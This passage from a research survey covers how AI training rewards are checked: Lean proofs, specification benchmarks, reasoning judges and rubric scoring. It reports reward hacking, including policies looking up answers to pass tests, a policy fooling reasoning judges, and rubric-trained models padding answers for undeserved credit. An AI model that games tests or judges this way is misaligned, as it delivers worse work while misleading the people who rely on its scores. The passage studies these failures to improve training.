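Such faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any because the statements were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another set, the faulty statements were easier than the intended ones, and scores fell after correction. An AI system called Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version that was weaker than his question.

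The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success for a proof that the kernel had not fully checked. Lean's developers have since fixed this bug, but at least three of the proofs published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on it.

Checking whether a formal statement matches its English original also requires judgment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches in 92 problems. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is good enough to decide what an expert should check first, but not to replace the expert.

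### Proving programs and writing specifications

Software specifications are usually longer than mathematical statements, and people are less likely to agree on them. In CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 small programming problems, an agent first writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed the whole process for one problem.

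Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran three newer agents on CLEVER for *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of the findings. On problems with sound references and other materials, the best agent went from description to proven program up to 96.2% of the time, so for programs this small, the specification had become a bigger obstacle than the proof.

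Comparison with a sound reference was not always a fair test either. Of the 80 problems with a sound reference, the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 produced defensible specifications for 78, but could prove only 65 of them equivalent to the reference. Most of the other 13 followed another reasonable reading of the English. For instance, a description may not say what a function should do with an empty list, so two careful people could specify it differently. Sosso and colleagues also asked for up to four readings of each unresolved problem, and only 15 of the 290 resulting specifications matched. "Defensible" is a softer measure than "equivalent" because the agents judged it themselves and the researchers only inspected those judgments.

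Besides the specification, proof is still an obstacle for more complex programs. *AutoSpec* (2026) gives agents both the program and its specification, so they only have to write the proof. The best of eight agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, completed 73.0% of 159 tasks, and all eight did worse on the harder group.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to ordinary programming, where there is code but no specification. An agent receives a Python program and must write a Lean version, state theorems about how it should behave, and prove them. Two of the agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, always produced files that Lean could read without errors. But their theorems scored no more than 0.105, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely they matched those of human experts. The best score for any system was 0.156.

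Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard as proving them. Their benchmark is intended to replace fallible tests with proof, but it relies on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how well an agent's theorems matched the experts' theorems, so the numbers are less certain than they look. The researchers compared a different model's ratings with those of five people and found a correlation of 0.61, but this does not establish how accurate Sonnet is. An agent could also lose marks for stating true and useful theorems that the experts had not chosen, much as on CLEVER.

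### Where tests and proofs are much better

Tests and proofs remain far more reliable than model judges when people can state exactly what they want. On MATH-500, for example, the rule-based checker made far fewer errors than the language model. Lean's kernel can verify every step of a proof far too long for a person to read.

Policies also seem to exploit lenient tests less readily than they exploit lenient model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a policy with tests known to accept some wrong programs. This inflated the policy's reward but did not reduce its accuracy on new problems, and over 800 steps the policy did not learn to write more wrong programs that passed. One likely reason is that a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely passes the tests for the next. The policies in Qwen Team's experiment did find a trick that worked across problems,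 which was to look up the answer, but developers can partly prevent that by restricting what the policy can access.

Proof can help even when nobody has supplied the correct answers. In one method that Gupta and Joshi report, the model being trained answers a question many times, and its most common answer earns a reward only if a system can translate it into Lean and prove it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model trained this way scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. About 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong.

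Errors in tests and specifications are also easier to find and correct. A failed test comes with a particular input, which anyone can run again to check whether the program or the test is wrong. Provers can expose some bad specifications without human help. In *WybeCoder* (2026), most of the models proved that 12 specifications in another benchmark were impossible to meet. A corrected test or specification stays corrected, whereas a model judge may give a different verdict after its vendor updates it.

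Lu and colleagues use tests for anything a program can check and a language model to assess qualities such as readability. For security, proof has a further advantage over both because it covers every input, including the untested one an attacker will look for. For example, a proof can show that no user can read another's messages, but only if somebody thought to include that requirement.

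## Does training judges to reason make them better?

Training a language model to reason before it gives a verdict makes it a more accurate judge, mainly of answers that are either right or wrong. The improvement is smaller when the model judges which of two answers people would prefer, and only part of it carries over to a policy trained against the judge.

A judge that gives a verdict without reasoning depends on first impressions, such as how tidy a response looks. If it reasons first, it can solve the problem itself and look for the step where a response goes wrong. Instructions can make a judge reason, but they don't teach it which kinds of reasoning lead to correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning can teach this if the correct verdict is known.

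### Giving judgment an answer key

J1, the recipe that Whitehouse and colleagues developed at Meta, supplies the correct verdict by building pairs of responses in which one is worse by construction. It uses 22,000 pairs of two kinds:

- **Mathematics.** For 5,000 problems, the worse response is a model's solution that ends in a wrong answer.
- **Everyday requests.** For 17,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, a model writes an altered version of the request and then answers that version. Its answer becomes the worse response to the original request. For example, if someone asks for a weekend in Rome with small children and the altered request leaves out the children, the resulting plan may be well written but unsuitable.

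The judge reads the request and both responses, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Each training batch also contains the same pair in the opposite order, and a stricter version of the reward is 1 only if the judge is right both times, so a judge that always picks the first response gets 0. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct verdicts, without anyone grading the reasoning.

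The same pairs can train a judge that sees one response at a time. It scores the two responses separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better one gets the higher score. This judge cannot favour a response because of its position, but it produces more ties because it scores each response without seeing the other. Whitehouse and colleagues got their best results by training one model to judge both pairs and single responses.

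The trained judges usually list criteria, write their own reference answer, check the responses against it and reconsider their first impression. In one example, a judge compared two responses to a problem about the total of the sums of all two-number subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. The judge calculated that each number appears in five subsets, so the total is 5 × 21, or 105. It then accepted the response that reached 105 and found the addition error in the other.

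### Results on judge benchmarks

Averaged over five benchmarks, J1 training improved all three models that Whitehouse and colleagues tried:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 48.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 70B | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3 | 80.8 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 77.4 on the same benchmarks, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.4. Qwen3 probably gained the least because it already reasoned before answering. Small differences in these averages mean little. Giving the 8B model a reward of −1 instead of 0 for wrong verdicts lowered its average by 1.4 points, even though GRPO computes the same advantages either way when correct verdicts earn 1.

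Reinforcement learning accounts for part of J1's gain. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs, but by imitating good examples of reasoning and avoiding bad ones from a fixed collection. On questions with known answers, the 70B version of EvalPlanner picked the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the 70B version of J1. At 8B, EvalPlanner scored 52.8% and J1 scored 59.2%.

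Training did not eliminate judges' tendency to favor a response because of its position. The best 32B judge chose correctly about 76% of the time with the responses in either order, but it was correct in both orders for only 67% of pairs. Swapping the responses changed its verdict in 17% of cases.

The gains were also uneven. PPE, one of the five benchmarks, has one half with known answers and another that records which chatbot response people preferred. Llama 70B rose from 65.7 to 72.9 on the first half, but the published averages imply that it rose only from about 65.9 to 66.3 on the second. The 8B model improved by about four points on each half, so the 70B model may already have been near the highest score possible given how often people disagree about which response is better. Another possible explanation is that J1's training pairs teach a judge to notice wrong answers and ignored instructions,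 which helps less when both responses are competent and differ in taste or depth.

Several other projects have trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge, learned from 1.27 million examples and then from 237,000 pairs, and can combine up to 32 judgments of the same responses. It scored 59.8 on the half of PPE with known answers, while the best J1 judge scored 76.8 with under a tenth as many pairs. However, Qwen3 32B scored 66.5 before J1 training, so the comparison partly reflects a stronger starting model. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and Zhou (2026) first used a small set of selected examples to teach a model to reason about judgments. They then tried both a rule-based reward like J1's and a method in which a second model sorts good reasoning from bad. Their judges outperformed ones that only output a score, without further human labels. JudgeLRM, another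 of these judges, reasons only in words, as J1 does.

### Letting the judge run code

Reasoning in words is unreliable for some checks, such as counting. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A judge that reasoned in words counted 392 and approved the poem, while a judge that ran a line of Python counted only 321.

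Their judge, TIR-Judge, can write a short program, read its output and continue reasoning. It trained on about 26,000 sets of responses. People had labelled some of them, and programs or answer keys had determined the better response in others. The reward has three levels:

| Verdict | Code and format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No errors, at most three programs, right format | 1 |
| Correct | Any of these conditions broken | 0.1 |
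| Wrong | Any | 0 |

On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which discourages pointless programs.

An untrained model uses code clumsily, so the team tried two ways of training it. One version imitated about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning. The other alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own best attempts. The second did about as well as the first, and 1.2% better with a 4B model. A judge can therefore learn to use code without copying a stronger model, though it still needs training sets in which the best response is known.

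Xu and colleagues report that across seven benchmarks, their TIR-Judge scored up to 6.4% higher than other reasoning judges when rating single responses and up to 7.7% higher when comparing pairs. With 8 billion parameters, it outperformed 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges on PPE. At picking the best of several responses, it reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score.

A judge that runs code can check word counts, calculations and what a program does exactly. Many open-ended tasks include requirements of this kind, and a judge that gets them wrong can reward a policy for ignoring them. But code cannot determine whether the eucalyptus poem is good, and the rule against using it on general requests reflects that limit.

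### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

Judges often become less accurate during training because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those the judge learned from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) addressed this by retraining an ordinary reward model on samples from the policy, which researchers call on-policy training.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reasoning judges. Their policy, Qwen3 1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each of several mathematics problems whose solutions are hard for a rule-based checker to compare. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, labelled the answers right or wrong. They then used J1's method to train Qwen3 32B to judge the answers, with 18,774 examples. They used this judge, without reference answers, to train the policy on 3,000 problems.

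The team compared the judge with others by testing the policies trained with each one on five mathematics competitions. Most of the answers are simple numbers, so scoring them did not depend on a model's judgment.

| Judge | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2 |
| Athene 8B, a reward model | 29.8 |
| Skywork 8B, a reward model | 36.0 |
| AceMath 7B, a reward model for mathematics | 36.1 |
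| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prompted | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on Qwen3 8B's answers | 40.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

Reasoning judges clearly did better than reward models here, and not only because some were larger. Qwen3 1.7B, judging its own answers, beat reward models more than four times its size. Skywork, the best public reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time, barely improved the policy.

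The on-policy judge also beat a rule-based checker. When both had reference answers, the policy scored 43.2 with the judge and 35.7 with the checker. The scores were closer, at 40.9 and 39.6, on problems whose answers the checker could compare reliably. Most of the judge's advantage therefore came from problems where rules tend to reject correct answers.

The benefit of training the judge, rather than just prompting it, is much less certain. Prompting Qwen3 32B accounts for 6.7 points of the policy's 8.2-point gain, and training the judge added the other 1.5. Nearly all of that 1.5 comes from one competition. On the other four, the trained judge's advantage averages 0.3 points.

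Which answers the judge trains on seems to matter more. On those four competitions, the judge trained on the policy's answers led the two trained on other models' answers by 1.3 points, and those two did worse than the untrained judge. All three had become more accurate on answers like the ones they trained on, so a developer who tested them only on such answers would have expected all three to help.

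Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues report in *RLLM*, a separate account of the same experiments, that training raised the 32B judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%, but that this gain of about 10 points improved the policy by only about 2. They suggest this is partly because even a very accurate judge provides no signal when a policy's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong. The small gain fits the weak link between judge accuracy and training results that Plesner and colleagues found on open-ended tasks.

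A judge that doesn't reason can fail badly when answers are complex. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues used a 1.5B judge that compared final answers with a reference but didn't reason. It agreed with human labels on 83% of a set of disputed cases. On problems whose answers were equations, matrices and the like, training with this judge lowered a policy's average score from 13.3 to 9.5, while training with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge raised it to 31.8. On problems with short, simple answers, policies trained with the two judges scored almost the same, at 29.9 and 30.5.

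### Who judges the strongest model?

The successful judge in these experiments was nearly 20 times the size of the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 1.7B to judge its own answers, its judging accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy did a point worse than it had with the untrained judge. Training can teach a model to use its knowledge more carefully, but it probably adds little if the model cannot already tell right answers from wrong ones. A company training its most capable model has no larger model to use as the judge.

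One response, proposed in *URPO* (2025), is to use the same model as both policy and judge. Each training batch mixes problems with checkable answers, open-ended requests, and pairs with a known preference, so the model's judgment can improve along with its answers. By contrast, Aggarwal and colleagues trained their judge on the starting policy's answers and then left it unchanged. The risk of using one model for both is that it may fail to detect its own misconceptions when judging.

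The evidence is also thinnest for open-ended tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues tested these only with an untrained judge, Qwen3 1.7B, which compared its own responses in pairs. After training on these comparisons, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for the policy trained with Skywork. On Arena-Hard, it won 14.7% of the time on creative writing prompts, compared with 15.8% for the policy trained with Athene, but it beat both the Skywork and Athene policies on hard prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 decided the winners, so these results share the weaknesses of model judges.

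In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a 7B policy improved steadily while a reasoning judge compared its responses, but the benchmarks again had known answers. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges for open-ended requests, but one policy learned to game them so well that it also fooled the reference judge.

### The cost of reasoning

J1's judges write about 500 tokens to compare two responses and 300 to 400 to score one. If a policy writes eight responses to each prompt, scoring them one by one takes about 2,800 tokens of reasoning per prompt. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 verdicts, or about 28,000 tokens. A judge that gives a score without reasoning writes only a handful of tokens.

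Extra comparisons sometimes help. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts rose from 5.3% with single scores to 8.5% with pairs and 10.1% with groups of three. On creative writing, it rose from 12.4% to 14.7% with pairs but only to 13.1% with groups of three, and the margins of error overlap. Zhang and colleagues obtained their best policies mostly from judges that explained a verdict after giving it, so reasoning first is not always the best use of tokens.

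### Using the critique as well as the score

Training normally discards everything a judge writes except the score. *LLM-as-a-Coach*, a Microsoft paper from July 2026, turns the judge's analysis into advice the policy can learn from. In one example, the policy was asked for a travel guide chapter about Morocco and wrote that it was an amazing country with amazing food and amazing culture. The coach advised using varied, specific descriptions and replacing vague claims with details a reader can picture.

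The advice is general, so that it applies to other requests too. A teacher, which is a copy of the policy, receives the advice together with the request. The policy receives only the request. At every token of the policy's response, training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

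where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $e$ is the advice and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. With the advice in view, the teacher might give a lower probability to a third "amazing", and the policy learns to do the same. After training, the policy no longer needs the advice. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it cannot single out the repeated word.

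The paper compares this with GRPO on scores from 1 to 10. Both methods used the same rubrics and the same model for feedback, which was either the policy's starting version or GPT-4o. Two policies, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, each trained with both kinds of feedback and took five tests. The coached policies scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and lost one. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval:

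| Policy | Feedback from | Before | Score only | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Itself | 34.5% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o | 34.5% | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Itself | 43.6% | 45.9% | 50.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | GPT-4o | 43.6% | 44.7% | 48.5% |

Training on scores improved results more than coaching did on the training prompts, but less on new prompts. This suggests that the policies trained on scores had partly learned to produce what the judge scores highly. A policy could also absorb a coach's biases through the advice, but it would have no score to maximize.

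GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and graded every test, so the results may partly reflect its preferences, though a stronger evaluator showed the same trends. GPT-4o's feedback was no better overall than the policies' own. On the four benchmarks other than the held-out prompts, GPT-4o's feedback led to lower scores in six of eight comparisons, even though GPT-4o was also the grader. For these policies, changing how training used the feedback helped more than getting it from a different model.

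## Do rubrics make open-ended work easier to judge?

A rubric makes it easier to judge whether an answer contains the right things, but not whether it is good as a whole. Models trained on rubrics learn to meet more of the criteria. In medicine, though, strong judges who don't see the rubric often prefer the model's answers from before this training, because the later answers are much longer and contain more mistakes.

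Rubrics are meant to replace one hard judgment with many easy ones. A judge scoring medical advice from 1 to 10 must decide what matters and how much. With a rubric, someone has already decided both, and the judge only has to answer small questions, such as whether the advice mentions cooling a burn under running water.

### Scoring an answer

Plesner and colleagues give the formula that HealthBench uses:

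$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Negative weights are for things an answer should not do. The division makes 1 the highest possible score.

Suppose someone burns their hand on a pan and asks a model what to do. The model answers, "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, then put ice on it. See a doctor if the burn is bigger than your hand."

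| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says to cover the burn loosely | +3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends ice, which can damage the skin | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is $(8 + 5 - 6)/(8 + 5 + 3)$, or 0.44. Without the ice it would be 0.81. Some researchers instead award the six points for avoiding the ice and divide by all 22, which gives 0.59 with the ice and 0.86 without it. GRPO's advantages are the same under both scoring methods.

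Ten more paragraphs on the history of burn treatment would leave the score at 0.44, because no criterion concerns length or relevance.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10. Each criterion had to check exactly one thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be clear enough that most readers would reach the same verdict.

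Even so, two experts who marked the same answers against these criteria agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59. As a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.60. Splitting the verdict into small questions had not removed the disagreement.

Because experts are expensive, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether model-written rubrics could replace theirs in training a 7-billion-parameter policy:

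| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer. But the reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the 12-point gain over scoring with neither a rubric nor a reference. In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. This worked better than adding up separate verdicts on each item, so part of a rubric's value may come from showing the judge what to look for.

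In a separate test, the policy scored 37.2% with or without negative criteria, perhaps because it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

In the main comparison, training with rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% over training with ratings alone, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the results. The gain was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key.

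### When the judge credits what isn't there

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, including Gunjal, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how rubric training goes wrong. They first had candidate judges mark an untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and compared the results with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

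| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive and false negative rates are higher. All five judges gave too much credit more often than too little.

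The team then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS 120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria on which the panel was split as rejected.

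| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited rubric weight was undeserved. Some of the rise in that share may have happened only because real learning had slowed. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the judge drops it and then credits it again, and these chance changes make up more of the total once a policy stops improving.

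The scores nevertheless confirm that training had gone wrong. The policy's score from GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, kept rising, while its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy, but it should have stopped halfway.

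Larger policies did not exploit the weak judge noticeably more. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for two smaller policies.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to help sort all 53,447 undeserved credits and found three recurring failures. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate them. It requires an answer to state that in pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood.

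- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. An answer might say that plasma volume rises and leave out the rest.
- In 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer did not state. An answer might say that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason.
- In 29%, the judge matched the topic instead of the claim, for example by accepting "blood changes during pregnancy".

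The judge's instructions required every part of a criterion to be met, but this did not prevent the first kind of failure. PRBench's rule of one check per criterion should prevent many of those failures. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors overall as GPT-OSS 120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same, so a stronger judge may make fewer errors in a similar mix.

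The panel is expensive to run, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it would assign to the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. The gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's own score showed no sign of a change.

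### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the one trained by the strong judge in medicine. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
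| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics did little to reward brevity or accuracy. About 90% of their weight was on content an answer should include, and only 9% was on errors or content it should avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

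It is easy to list the facts an answer should include but very hard to list every way it could be misleading, bloated or irrelevant.

A judge error is a wrong verdict on a criterion, whereas a rubric error occurs when the score favours the worse answer even though every verdict is right. Mahmoud and colleagues isolated judge errors by comparing two judges on the same rubric, and rubric errors by comparing strong judges' preferences with and without the rubric. Wang and colleagues kept the rubric the same, so the biases they planted were judge errors. In software, the equivalent of a rubric error is a valid proof that a program meets an incomplete specification.

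A better judge fixes only the first kind of problem. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the rating still fell by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science. Rubrics alone don't protect a weak judge either, since giving them to a non-reasoning judge did not prevent gaming in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

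The size of the reversal is open to doubt. No people compared the answers, and the judges without a rubric were still told to consider conciseness and factual correctness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. A longer answer will usually contain more false claims even if the same share of its claims is false. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

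A second team found a similar reversal, but not in every field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, reports how often two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to one trained on rubrics:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, rubric training clearly helped by both judges' standards. In science, the verdict depends almost entirely on which judge one asks.

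### Is the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the damage more to adding up points across criteria than to missing criteria. When points are added up, a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting easy, minor criteria. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had agreed on for the case, including the requirement that the referral not be buried in text.

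The team tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording alone changed it. A developer can run this test on any rubric without training a model.

They then trained 4-billion-parameter policies on the same medical criteria and changed how the reward was calculated. "Key decisions" is the score on the physicians' agreed criteria, which played no part in training. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score.

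| Reward | Key decisions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, all of which must be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the calculation without rewording the criteria recovered a third or more of the loss, so summing the scores is part of the problem. Shorter answers alone hardly helped. The single overall score did as well as the team's own method (last row), consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that one rating based on the whole rubric beats a sum. But every trained policy remained far below the untrained model on key decisions, and in science, regrouping the original criteria helped little.

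### Revising the rubric during training

If nobody can list every fault in advance, another option is to add criteria as faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer that also includes an irrelevant remark about acids still gets all nine. In the paper's method, a model compares the current policy's answer with one from a control policy and turns the differences it finds into new criteria.

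Later methods differ in what they revise. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate good outputs from bad ones, and keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed so that rewards stay comparable. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy, using cases where a rubric failed to tell outputs apart. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes a simpler defence, Rubric Dropout, which omits some criteria at random at each step so that the list keeps changing.

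Revising rubrics during training requires more calls to the judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026) reports that a training step with 32 outputs takes 32 calls with a fixed rubric, 40 with criteria from pairwise comparisons, and about 80 with its own method, in which the rubrics and the policy evolve as opponents.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested how much revision helps, with the same starting model and medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used. They compared it with a reward that penalises padding. For this reward, a judge splits each answer into sentences and finds the share that are both necessary and correct, called precision. The reward combines precision $P$ with rubric coverage $C$:

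$$F = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An answer scores 0.62 if it covers 80% of the rubric and half of its sentences are necessary and correct (50% precision). If padding doubles its length, its coverage stays the same, but its precision falls to 25% and its score to 0.38.

| Training reward | Coverage | Characters per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 2,432 | |
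| Fixed rubric | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Fixed rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Rubric revised during training | 38.7% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Revising the rubric helped, but the policy still lost about 90% of comparisons. The two general criteria, which required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, helped even less. They were two items in a long list, so a policy could fail both and make up the points on other items.

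The 68% is partly due to the test, because GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour the short, accurate answers that the precision reward trains for. With different instructions, however, the figure was 84.8%. Rewarding a policy simply for giving answers that a judge preferred to the untrained model's did nearly as well as the 68%, at 65.4%, but covered only 27.5% of the rubric.

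### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) does not use a fixed rubric. It treats an answer as fully correct only if it passes every possible check, so one failed check is enough to reject it. A second model, the critic, picks the check that the answer seems most likely to fail, and an external tool runs only that check.

For a biography, the critic flags one claim as probably false, and the tool checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns a reward if the claim is false, and the policy earns it if the claim is true. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new kinds of mistake as the policy stops making the old ones.

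These are the results for Qwen3 8B on eight-sentence biographies:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic picks one fact | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic did as well as checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks. Choosing carefully which facts to check matters because, by the end, only about one in nine was wrong, so checking a random fact would usually find no error.

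In programming, the critic proposes a test that the code might fail. Training with this critic raised the average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the dataset's own tests. The gain is small, though the policy trained with the critic used only 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

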